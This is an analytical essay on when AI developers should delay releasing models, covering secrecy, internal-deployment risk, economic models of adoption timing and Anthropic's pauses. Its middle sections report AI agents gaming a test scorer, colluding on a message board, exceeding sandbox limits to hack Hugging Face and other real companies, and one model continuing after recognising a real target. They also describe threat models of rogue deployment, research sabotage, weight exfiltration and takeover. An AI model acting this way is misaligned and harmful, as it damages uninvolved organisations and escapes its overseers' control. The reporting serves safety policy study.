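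Requiring everyone's consent doesn't solve the problem either, because one mistaken developer can then block a safe and useful finding. If each of five developers independently has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking such a finding dangerous, there is a 41% chance that at least one will block it. Bostrom and colleagues count this as a form of the unilateralist's curse in which one developer wrongly prevents a disclosure instead of wrongly making one.

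Besides voting, they suggest that developers share their evidence and reasoning before deciding, though that may not be possible when the information itself is dangerous. Developers who can't consult each other can set themselves a higher standard for acting. In one version of the model, four people whose estimates are typically off by a certain amount should each act only if their own estimate is above the break-even point by at least that amount. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, likewise argues that people who allow for their own fallibility largely escape the curse.

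Groups can also defer to an institution or create one. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines. AI developers would find this harder, because each could make a lot of money by breaking the agreement.

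Another LessWrong essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, objects that people who defied the majority have often done a lot of good. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, a pioneer of hand-washing in hospitals. People already have many reasons to conform, from loyalty to fear of punishment, and a new principle of conformity would add another.

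Bostrom and colleagues accept that the historical record may not support their principle. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. One of their answers is that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have wanted the papers released. They also suspect that we remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures.

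The objection is strongest when someone wants to expose wrongdoing, because the people with access to the evidence may be the ones it incriminates. It is much weaker for instructions that would help someone build a weapon. The essay allows for caution there, on the grounds that people already understand the dangers of weapons technology. In AI, developers often disagree about whether a finding is dangerous at all, which is when the curse does the most damage. One commenter on the essay sensibly proposed that people "think unilaterally, act multilaterally."

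### MIRI's closed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on keeping advanced AI under control, tried secrecy as a general policy. MIRI announced in its *2018 Update* that it would keep most of its results inside the organisation unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety.

Its main reason was that nobody could predict where its theoretical work would lead. Some insights might resemble interval arithmetic, which tracks the error in a calculation but doesn't make computers faster, and these would be safe to publish. Others might resemble probability theory, which was central to the discovery of machine learning, even though a programmer can build a system that recognises cats without thinking much about probability. An insight of that kind could help people build more powerful AI long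 before anyone could control it.

Bostrom recommends sharing safety techniques only if not too much other sensitive information spreads with them. MIRI doubted that it could tell in advance whether a disclosure would meet that condition, which is a serious problem for his advice.

MIRI also thought secrecy would help its researchers think. Some had been avoiding ideas that might be dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. The Federal Reserve study gives this claim some independent support. MIRI added that writing for outsiders took time and that few of them had benefited from its half-finished ideas. It admitted that the policy would make it harder to work with outside researchers on the same problems, and called this "a real cost".

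MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported that the research had made less concrete progress than expected and that the institute was scaling it back. MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that this research, begun in 2017, had "largely failed", meaning that he and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. According to MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), the institute still kept most of its other research private by default too, though it had published some. By 2024 it was turning towards policy and public outreach, which it had deliberately set aside in 2018.

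We can't conclude that secrecy caused MIRI's work to fail, because the problem was extremely hard and no similar group was working in the open for comparison. An outside specialist who had seen the work in 2019 might have found an error or agreed with everything. But because MIRI kept the work private, outsiders can't tell whether the ideas were wrong or MIRI gave up on them too soon, so another group could spend years repeating the same mistakes.

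MIRI at least announced its failure. A company with products to sell has more reason to hide a failure, and can always claim that the details are too dangerous to publish. Bostrom warns that "secrecy breeds corruption", and quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's observation that people in secretive organisations learn to use secrets to advance their careers. METR's right to comment publicly on what Anthropic removes from its assessments partly remedies this.

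## Risks while a model is held back from the public

A developer that keeps a model from the public usually goes on using it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how researchers first train and test a model in closed environments, then employees use it for practical work, and outsiders get it last. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the share of OpenAI's computing power that goes into writing AI code internally grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026. Anthropic said in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. A model may therefore be helping to build the next one before anyone outside the company can use it.

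### Dangers that come before release

The large developers' safety policies long centred on testing a model before release. METR made an early objection in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), arguing that a powerful model can endanger people who never use it, even before it has any customers. Testing before sale makes sense for a car or a toy, which mainly endangers the customer.

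A criminal or government that steals an unreleased model's weights can use the model however it likes, and tests before release do little to stop that. A developer can stop misuse by customers by closing the service, and misuse by staff by ending internal use. But the weights are worth stealing for as long as they exist, so METR considers training a model much harder to undo than using or releasing it.

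Employees could also misuse the model. Researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safeguards of the public product. Transformer suggests that an insider could use one to organise a large cyberattack.

Finally, the model could act in ways nobody intended. METR's examples include sabotaging research, copying its own weights to outside computers and winning over human supporters. A model that writes the code for experiments could sabotage research subtly, by altering a few results or steering researchers towards dead ends. Tests that begin only after staff have used the model for months can't prevent any of this from happening in the meantime.

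METR still considered tests before release necessary. It wanted developers to test models before widespread internal use as well, forecast their abilities before training, protect weights better, monitor internal use, and give whistleblowers stronger protection. It also asked them to publish their policies for unreleased models. METR accepted that secrecy gives some security, since thieves are less likely to look for a model they haven't heard of.

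Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) called the governance of internal deployment a "critical blind spot". Apollo reasoned that the companies that build the most advanced systems will be the first to use them. AI companies and independent experts think such systems may match or surpass human abilities by 2030. If they are right, a model's most consequential use could come while only its developer has it.

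In early 2026, METR studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored the models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't make it very hard to shut down. METR expected that limit to weaken substantially within months.

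The companies took part voluntarily and could have withdrawn without anyone announcing it. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly support and that mattered little to its conclusions. Any resulting distortion probably made the findings too mild.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can build working attacks on software. It had switched off the filters used in its products, because a refusal doesn't show whether a model has the skill to do the task. It relied on an isolated environment to contain the agents. Most of the activity that followed came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. A few staff used this model, and OpenAI never meant to release it.

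OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces it partly to tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model. The agents kept trying them and began leaving each other messages on a shared internal service that OpenAI had provided for a different purpose. 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among the 198.

METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI, examined about 1,300 records of the agents' work. In the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board to help each other cheat and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The motive they gave most often in their written reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They rarely seemed to be trying to deceive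 people.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one machine. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. The agents also got into OpenAI's own systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for the company's security monitoring.

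OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Used a message board and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed |
| 27 June | Searched the research network for ways to move through it | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded a shared service that they had taken over | Took the service offline, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
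| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
| 19 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems | Responded to an alert and stopped the test |
| 20–21 July | | Linked its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face and then the public |

Hugging Face detected the attack on its own, reported it to law enforcement and published an account on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI linked its own agents to the attack on 20 July, when it found that they had collected credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced in response.

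OpenAI told the public ten days after the break-in began, which is fairly quick. But its staff had seen agents reaching the internet without permission almost eight weeks before the company made the connection. In early July, the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't know how significant the message board was. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

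The company also found that training had encouraged this behaviour. When tools were missing or broken, agents sometimes completed a task by exploiting weaknesses in their environment. Training rewarded them for succeeding, so they did this more often as it went on. The danger was therefore growing well before any decision about release.

### Other companies' breaches

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The models were supposed to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional company's network, in an environment run by the security firm Irregular. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the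 two companies had left them connected.

The three models involved behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognised that the system was real, but carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. It had considered that it might be on the real internet and then reasoned its way back to believing that everything was simulated.
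- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. This view is persuasive for the research model, which stopped once it knew the truth, but much less persuasive for Opus 4.7. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5's efforts to publish the package fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed.

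The earliest of the three breaches happened in April, but Anthropic didn't find any of them until 23 and 24 July. It began telling the victims on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had been able to reach hadn't noticed anything. Routine spot checks would probably have missed the breaches too, because someone reading 1,000 of the test records at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one of the six records involved.

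Meta and Google had similar cases. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Meta's Muse model hacked another company during a test by Irregular, after what Meta called a "misconfiguration" let it onto the internet. Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May during a test of its hacking skills, by guessing passwords or using credentials it found in public. Google disclosed this on 18 September, about four months later, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

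### Is private testing safer than release?

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the Hugging Face attack to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and landing on people who weren't passengers (quoted in Transformer). The victims had not agreed to take part in a test, and most didn't know one was under way. Keeping a model private protects such people only if the developer can contain it.

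Private tests with the safeguards switched off can even be more dangerous than ordinary use. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked systems outside its task during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the public product's instructions and software. These results are preliminary and come from OpenAI itself. METR and Redwood had agreed to study only the agents' behaviour, so they did not check whether the safeguards would have worked.

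These cases are much better evidence for stronger containment and faster responses than for early public launch as the safer choice. A developer that wants to release quickly still has to run the same kind of test to find out how well its model can attack computers. The model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face was never meant for the public, and releasing it would have made it available to people who wanted to attack companies.

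OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal use that involves tools. It also has its strongest models try to escape from its closed systems, to find weaknesses first. Agents can still get out. In September, one reached a public chatbot, but OpenAI stopped the run within three hours.

The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to fully investigate future incidents of this kind. They would find out which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledges that this could take months, so it suggests shorter investigations first to give the public the basic facts.

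### The internal-public gap

Some people who worry about these risks think delaying release can make them worse. *Beware delaying public deployment*, published by AI Futures Notes in summer 2026, shortly before the Hugging Face attack, gives the fullest version of this argument. It concerns the internal-public gap, the difference in capability between the best model a developer uses itself and the best one the public can use.

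The writer imagines how an AI system might take over:

1. A company uses a new model for its own AI research but does not release it.
2. The model helps to build a more capable successor, and its goals influence the successor's goals.
3. The company releases the successor. If the successor has the ability and the desire to take over, it does. Otherwise the company uses it to build another model, and the process repeats.

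By the time a model is released, it may be too late to prevent a disaster. A model with superhuman abilities might appear safe in tests or outmanoeuvre the people who wanted to hold it back. It might also escape, or a thief might publish its weights. Competing companies and governments would want to use such a valuable system anyway. This is an argument for concentrating safety efforts on the first step, when a company lets a model do research for it.

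The same reasoning applies if the model is loyal to a few people at the company rather than pursuing goals of its own. A wide gap between the company's internal and public models would give those people abilities that nobody else had. It would also leave the public and most of the government unaware of how far AI had advanced, and deprive outside researchers of a useful tool.

When progress speeds up, the same delay leaves a wider gap between a developer's private models and its public ones. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a four-month delay leaves about as large a gap as an eight-month delay would have left a year earlier.

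One tentative conclusion is that developers shouldn't delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. For models that can almost fully automate AI research, it would be best to release them before using them for that research. But a model that would be unacceptably dangerous to use might also be too dangerous to train.

### What the argument concedes

AI Futures Notes accepts that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term, particularly for the first models that could help someone cause a catastrophe. The effect over one to five years is less clear, because public use also teaches people about the risks and lets more defenders prepare. It also concedes that the best protection against misuse might be to keep public models far behind private ones, so that defenders always have better models than attackers. That would be expensive and require great discipline,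 and society would be less prepared for any sudden jump in the public models.

The writer says the biggest disadvantage of early release is plausibly its effect on AI research. Rivals can use a public model in their own research or train on its answers, which speeds up the whole field and shortens the leader's lead. Developers could try to block these uses, as Anthropic has begun to do, but a filter would have to distinguish frontier research from ordinary programming.

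A delayed release could also be a first step towards slowing everything else. Anthropic's three delays of November 2026, for example, covered release, internal use and training. The writer's objection doesn't apply to a company that slows all three.

### Replies to the gap argument

Limited outside access may provide much of what the writer wants from a public release. METR was able to examine Anthropic's internal data and interview its staff, which is how the public learned that the company's progress had doubled in speed. Even millions of users could not have worked that out from Claude's answers. METR and Redwood also read OpenAI records that no customer would see, and learned from them why the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

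The writer answers that giving access to selected partners provides only some of the benefits of public release, and that people understand a model's abilities much better when everyone can try it. That is probably true of public awareness. Selected access also leaves the developer in control. OpenAI, for instance, doesn't let Transluce publish results on internal-only models. But these are reasons to give evaluators better terms, which developers could do without giving criminals access to the model.

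The attack on Hugging Face supports both sides. The company tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their filters blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack commands, so it had to use the open-weight GLM-5.2. The attackers were running on an unreleased model without filters while the defenders were using a public one, which is the kind of imbalance the writer fears. But releasing OpenAI's best model with the usual filters wouldn't have helped Hugging Face, whereas approving its security team in advance for a less restricted version would have.

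The argument for early release is weakest for Claude Mythos. Attackers can do great harm without causing a global catastrophe, so the claim that the risk of one was low is not enough to justify releasing Mythos soon after training. In May, three months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos, open-source maintainers had patched only a small share of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. An immediate release would have given attackers a tool for finding the unpatched flaws.

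Public release also makes the internal copy safer only if outsiders discover a dangerous tendency and the company then stops using the model for research. One reader replied that the essay's real implication was to delay development and internal use. Such a delay fits the writer's reasoning better than an early release does, because the writer says the danger begins at that stage.

### Which rules apply before release

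The writer's other complaint is that many safety rules delay only release. That is broadly correct, with some exceptions:

| Rule or proposal | Status in late 2026 | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Mainly when a developer offers a large model in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | In force | At release, for the public report; at regular intervals, for summaries of internal risks sent to the state |
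| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | At release, for a similar public report |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary | Before a wider release |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary | At any stage, for outside assessments of a company's safety controls |
| OpenAI's safety reviews | Company policy | Before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release |
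| Amodei's proposed legislation | Proposal | Before training or internal use, as well as before release |

Restrictions on a model's release can leave the developer's internal use unrestricted. The US government's requests to OpenAI in June, for example, concerned only who outside the company could use the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reports that officials would approve customers one at a time, and that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, warned the company not to proceed until more agencies had agreed. The export controls on Anthropic's models went further by covering foreign nationals on its staff, which may have slowed internal use, but they didn't stop the company from developing new models.

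WPXI reports that Amodei's much broader proposal would require risk assessments and block the training or deployment of models above certain levels of ability unless safety had improved to match. According to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*, companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using their newest models to develop better ones, while Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait.

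OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring companies to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be "safety cases", the detailed, evidence-based arguments that engineers prepare in industries such as aviation. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make them as rigorous for AI, because new abilities keep producing unexpected behaviour.

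Liability could also give companies a reason to contain their internal tests properly, whether or not they plan to release the model, because they may have to pay for any damage the tests cause. AI Futures Notes raises the concern that making companies pay for serious harm would only delay releases, but this assumes that internal use doesn't harm anyone directly. The attack on Hugging Face disproved that assumption within weeks, and California is now suing OpenAI over the attack.

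Rules on internal use are harder to enforce than rules on release. A regulator can see when a product goes on sale, but not when an engineer starts using a new model to write training code. Mandatory incident reports would help only if they covered cases like the Hugging Face attack, and California's might not cover them. Without such reports, inspectors would depend on company records, evaluators with access to those records, and employees who feel safe enough to speak.

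## How long to wait, and what competition changes

A developer can delay a model before training it, before using it internally or before releasing it. At each point, the developer faces a problem that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't foresee its harms. By the time the harms are obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

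A developer that keeps its model private can still change it, but won't see the harms that appear only in use. If it releases the model, it will see those harms but may no longer be able to correct them. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that people can easily reverse. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) similarly prefers more small-scale experiments to a pause in AI development, because experiments can reveal harms while there is still time to limit the damage.

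### An illustrative rule

The following rule is only an illustration, with invented numbers, but it shows which facts a developer needs. Suppose a model has at most one serious flaw:

- q is the chance that the flaw exists.
- r is the monthly rate at which private work finds and fixes it.
- D is the damage it does if the developer releases the model without fixing it.
- B is the benefit people lose for each month of delay.

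After T months of private work, the chance that the model still has the flaw is q·e^(−rT). Further work reduces the expected damage by q·r·e^(−rT)·D a month, so waiting longer pays while

q·r·e^(−rT)·D > B

The best wait is therefore ln(qrD/B) ÷ r months, or no wait at all if qrD is smaller than B to begin with.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a flaw (q = 0.1) and private work would take a little over three months on average to find it (r = 0.3). Each month of delay loses 10 units of benefit, and the flaw does 200 units of harm a month until somebody stops it.

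| Situation | Damage (D) | Best wait | Chance of releasing the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocable release; users expose the flaw in half a month on average | 100 | None | 10% |
| Irrevocable release; the harm lasts 24 months | 4,800 | 8.9 months | 0.7% |
| Irrevocable release; a rival's release would cause 90% of the damage anyway | 480 | 1.2 months | 6.9% |

With these numbers, a developer can launch a hosted model today but should wait almost nine months before publishing the same model's weights. The immediate hosted launch is justified only if the developer notices problems quickly, because some private work is worthwhile whenever a flaw would go on doing harm for more than about 1.7 months after release. A developer that can withdraw a model but doesn't monitor it should therefore wait too.

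### What the rule leaves out

The rule works badly for catastrophes. The wait grows with the logarithm of D, so a thousand times more damage adds only 23 months. If private work has no chance of finding the flaw (r = 0), the rule implies that the developer should release immediately, however terrible the flaw might be, because waiting would achieve nothing. The rule only sets a release date and doesn't include the option of never releasing the model. When a flaw could kill large numbers of people, the developer first has to decide whether it is acceptable to impose the remaining risk on anybody.

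The chance of a flaw, q, is also unknown. In the irrevocable case, a developer who puts it at 2% should wait 3.5 months, and one who puts it at 50% should wait 14.3 months. The company's own staff are usually best placed to estimate q, but they may also want to launch. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) point out in *Robust Technology Regulation* that the scientists and companies who know most about a technology often disagree with regulators about how far to develop it, and so have little incentive to report their beliefs truthfully. A regulator that asks a company for its estimate of q should therefore also ask for the evidence behind it.

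The rate r won't stay constant in practice, because repeating the same tests soon stops turning up new faults. The rule also assumes that a model does no harm while the developer keeps it private, but the attack on Hugging Face showed that it can. And the rule subtracts one person's harm from another's benefit, whether or not either agreed to the exchange.

### Learning over time and learning from use

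Economists who have modeled the same choice more carefully reach opposite conclusions about early use, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people discover harm.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it won't be able to switch back. Society learns by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes one less likely. The speed of learning doesn't depend on how many sectors use the technology.

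A sector should adopt the technology only when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it. That loss depends on the current chance that the technology is harmful, how soon the harm would appear, how likely the sector is to be unable to switch back, and how much damage it would then suffer. As the chance that the technology is harmful falls, adoption becomes worthwhile in more dangerous sectors. Adoption therefore starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure that the technology is safe.

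In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is harmful, and if it is, the disaster takes an average of 20 years to appear. Half the sectors using it could not switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is harmful falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Society should take about 40 years to adopt the technology everywhere if it would raise annual growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it would raise growth to 3.8%.

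In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. They assume a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so the possible loss grows along with the benefit. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable relative to the present, so a short delay matters less.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that society learns about AI's harms by using it. In his model, society chooses how widely to use AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the extent of its use, from zero with no use to certainty with full use.

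Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but does damage of 4 if it is harmful, and there is a 30% chance that it is. Using it fully in the first period loses 0.2 on average, but people then know whether to continue. There is a 70% chance that AI is harmless and they can enjoy the benefit again. If they value the second period 10% less, that benefit is worth 0.9 today, so the chance of getting it adds 0.63. The trial is therefore worth 0.43 overall.

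In this example, a trial pays as long as the chance of harm is below about 39%, compared with 25% if nobody learned anything from it. (Gans's January 2024 draft prints a formula that would put the limit at 61%, but one of its signs doesn't match the calculation it comes from.)

The result depends on people being able to stop using AI after adopting it. If they couldn't, full use at a 30% chance of harm would lose 0.38, and it would be better not to start. When the chance of harm is somewhat lower, Gans finds that partial use can be best even if it is irreversible, because it provides some information without committing everybody.

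In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) study a third way of learning, in which developers run beta tests. Gans notes that these tests reveal harm without actual adoption. But a company may not pay for enough testing when other people suffer much of the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues find that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing is enough by itself. If tests are cheap, compulsory testing combined with liability for the harm comes close to the best result.

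| | How people discover harm | Can they stop using it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | By waiting, whether or not anybody uses the technology | Often not | Adopt slowly, starting where damage would be smallest |
| Gans | By using it | Modelled both ways | Adopt early if people can stop; be more cautious if they can't |
| Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles | By testing it before adoption | Not the main issue | Require tests and make developers liable |

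### Which assumption fits AI?

Each assumption fits some harms. OpenAI could have found GPT-4o's sycophancy with a few hundred test conversations, so beta testing describes that case well. But Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. For example, a developer can't find out in a laboratory how a generation of pupils is affected when all of them have chatbots.

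Acemoglu and Lensman also use schools as an example, but they suggest that once secondary schools adopt tools like ChatGPT, the tools may be impossible to remove even if they clearly harm learning. Both arguments are plausible, and together they form Collingridge's dilemma, in which the harms that only wide use can reveal are often the hardest to reverse once use is widespread.

Small trials can partly avoid this. Learning about most faults in a model doesn't increase in proportion to use, although Gans assumes it does. A modest trial group can expose even a rare failure within days, so opening the model to everyone saves little time. A few schools could also try a chatbot for a year while similar schools did without it. Such trials wouldn't show how an entire job market would respond, but they would provide much of the information from a full release with little of the harm. Acemoglu and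 Lensman leave trials in a few sectors for later work, and say they assumed learning was independent of use mostly for simplicity.

A company can't use any of these models to choose the month to launch a product. A whole technology might take forty years to spread through an economy, while an AI developer may replace its best model within months. The numbers are also guesses. For instance, Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20% chance of disaster by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for less extreme harms.

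### How a rival changes the sum

In the illustrative rule, a rival's release cut the best wait from 8.9 months to 1.2. That calculation counted only a tenth of the damage, on the assumption that the rival's model would cause the rest anyway, but it counted all of the benefit lost by waiting. This is hard to justify for a developer trying to do what is best for the public, because a similar model would probably provide much of the benefit too. If the benefit lost by waiting also falls by 90%, the best wait goes back to 8.9 months. From the public's point of view, a rival's release is a reason to hurry only if the rival's model would account for a larger share of the harm than of the benefit.

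A company may lose customers to a rival while it waits, so each month of delay hurts it more than it hurts the public. It also expects to pay for only part of the damage. Even without a rival, a company that expected to pay for a tenth of the damage would wait 1.2 months, when the public would be better off if it waited 8.9. Acemoglu and Lensman find that private companies adopt a new technology too fast for the same reason. They consider taxing its use, or banning it in the most dangerous sectors until people know more.

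Rivals can also make each other hurry. Suppose two companies are about to publish models with the same possible flaw, and each waits only 1.2 months because it expects the other to publish. The expected loss from damage and delay combined is about 345 units. If both waited 8.9 months, the loss would be about 122. Both companies might prefer the longer wait, but neither can get most of the benefit by waiting alone.

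An agreement between rival companies would help, but they can't always make one. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". Competition law, for example, may stop rivals from agreeing to delay their products.

### Anthropic's first Claude and Claude Mythos

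Anthropic has held back models several times while competing with companies that might not do the same. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly because its leaders feared setting off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023 and said the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed by then.

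The delay may have put off the rush to build chatbots by a few months, but it didn't prevent it. It also let OpenAI become the company most people associated with AI. The decision wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the race would probably have started earlier if Anthropic had launched first. But it shows that one company can achieve little by waiting if a competitor is nearly ready.

Anthropic delayed the general release of Claude Mythos until it had stronger safeguards against hacking, according to Amodei's account as reported in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). The company first had models of this class in February 2026 and didn't make them generally available until June. In the meantime, only selected defenders could use them. Amodei wrote, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

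That estimate comes from Amodei, who was defending the decision in a reply to a critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. He listed the delay among nine choices that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially. But the basic claim is plausible. At the end of August, about six months after Anthropic first had its models, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos on some hacking tests. Anthropic had kept its models from general customers for four of those six months.

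Safety may not have been the only reason for the delay. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* suggests that Anthropic was also short of computing power. It had just stopped customers from using their Claude subscriptions with outside agent software, and its chat service had been down for 1.27% of the previous 90 days, or about 27 hours. A company that can't serve many more users loses less revenue by limiting access. This evidence is circumstantial, and both explanations could be true. In the illustrative rule, the danger would have raised D and the shortage would have lowered B, and both changes favor a longer wait.

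### The dropped pause pledge

Anthropic once promised to wait regardless of what its competitors did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy set out capability levels and the protections required at each. If Anthropic couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause both development and deployment.

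On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped this commitment. According to GovAI, its main reason was that the risk of catastrophe depends on what all leading developers do. If Anthropic stopped and the others didn't, it would fall behind without making the world much safer.

This is the argument in the third row of the illustrative rule, and it has the same weakness. Every developer can use it, so each may decline to pause because of the others. It also applied just as well when Anthropic made the promise, because the company had always had competitors. A pause pledge was valuable because it would hold even when pausing hurt the company.

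The essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3 A Matter of Trust* concludes that now "there are no commitments, only statements of intent." Its writer thinks this is better than pretending that the old promises were binding, but regrets losing them. Anthropic has said that treating a broken promise as a serious matter had improved its safety work.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in the same month that it had its first Mythos-class models, just before it began holding them back. It delayed the release of this valuable product by four months. A company can show restraint without a pledge, but customers, rivals and governments can't plan around restraint that depends on what its leaders decide each time.

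### The measures of November 2026

In an essay on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced or described several delays. They affect different stages of a model's life, and only the first delays public release.

| Measure | What it delays | Length | Who can end or extend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Until misuse classifiers improve | Anthropic |
| Limited internal deployment | Full use of one frontier model by staff | While Anthropic tested it and strengthened controls | Anthropic |
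| Later pre-training | The start of training for the next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic |
| Voluntary waiting period | Use of a new frontier model to build more capable successors | 14 days | Anthropic |
| Proposed law | The same use, at every frontier developer | 60 to 90 days | A qualified agency could extend it |

Anthropic delayed pre-training mainly to protect the next model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, no safety incident prompted the delay, which let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That is a concrete result, although it's unclear from the total how many of the issues were serious.

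The waiting periods are meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models, which then build even better ones. Amodei says today's models can't do this without people but may be able to soon. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the 14-day wait as an experiment. The wait applies to models that advance the frontier, and Anthropic may still use them for safety work during that time.

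Amodei compares such a wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The comparison fits because a fixed wait slows development proportionally more as development speeds up. An extra 14 days adds about 8% to the time a company needs to produce a new generation of models if that takes six months, but almost half if AI cuts it to one month. If each generation had to help build the next, a 90-day wait would limit a company to about four generations a year, however fast its models could work. In practice, the wait would slow the company less than this because staff could continue with older models.

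Patel's proposal would require 90 days of public use before a model may help build its successor. Amodei's wait gives the developer and its evaluators time to study the model, but it doesn't require anyone outside the company to use it or narrow the gap between internal and public models.

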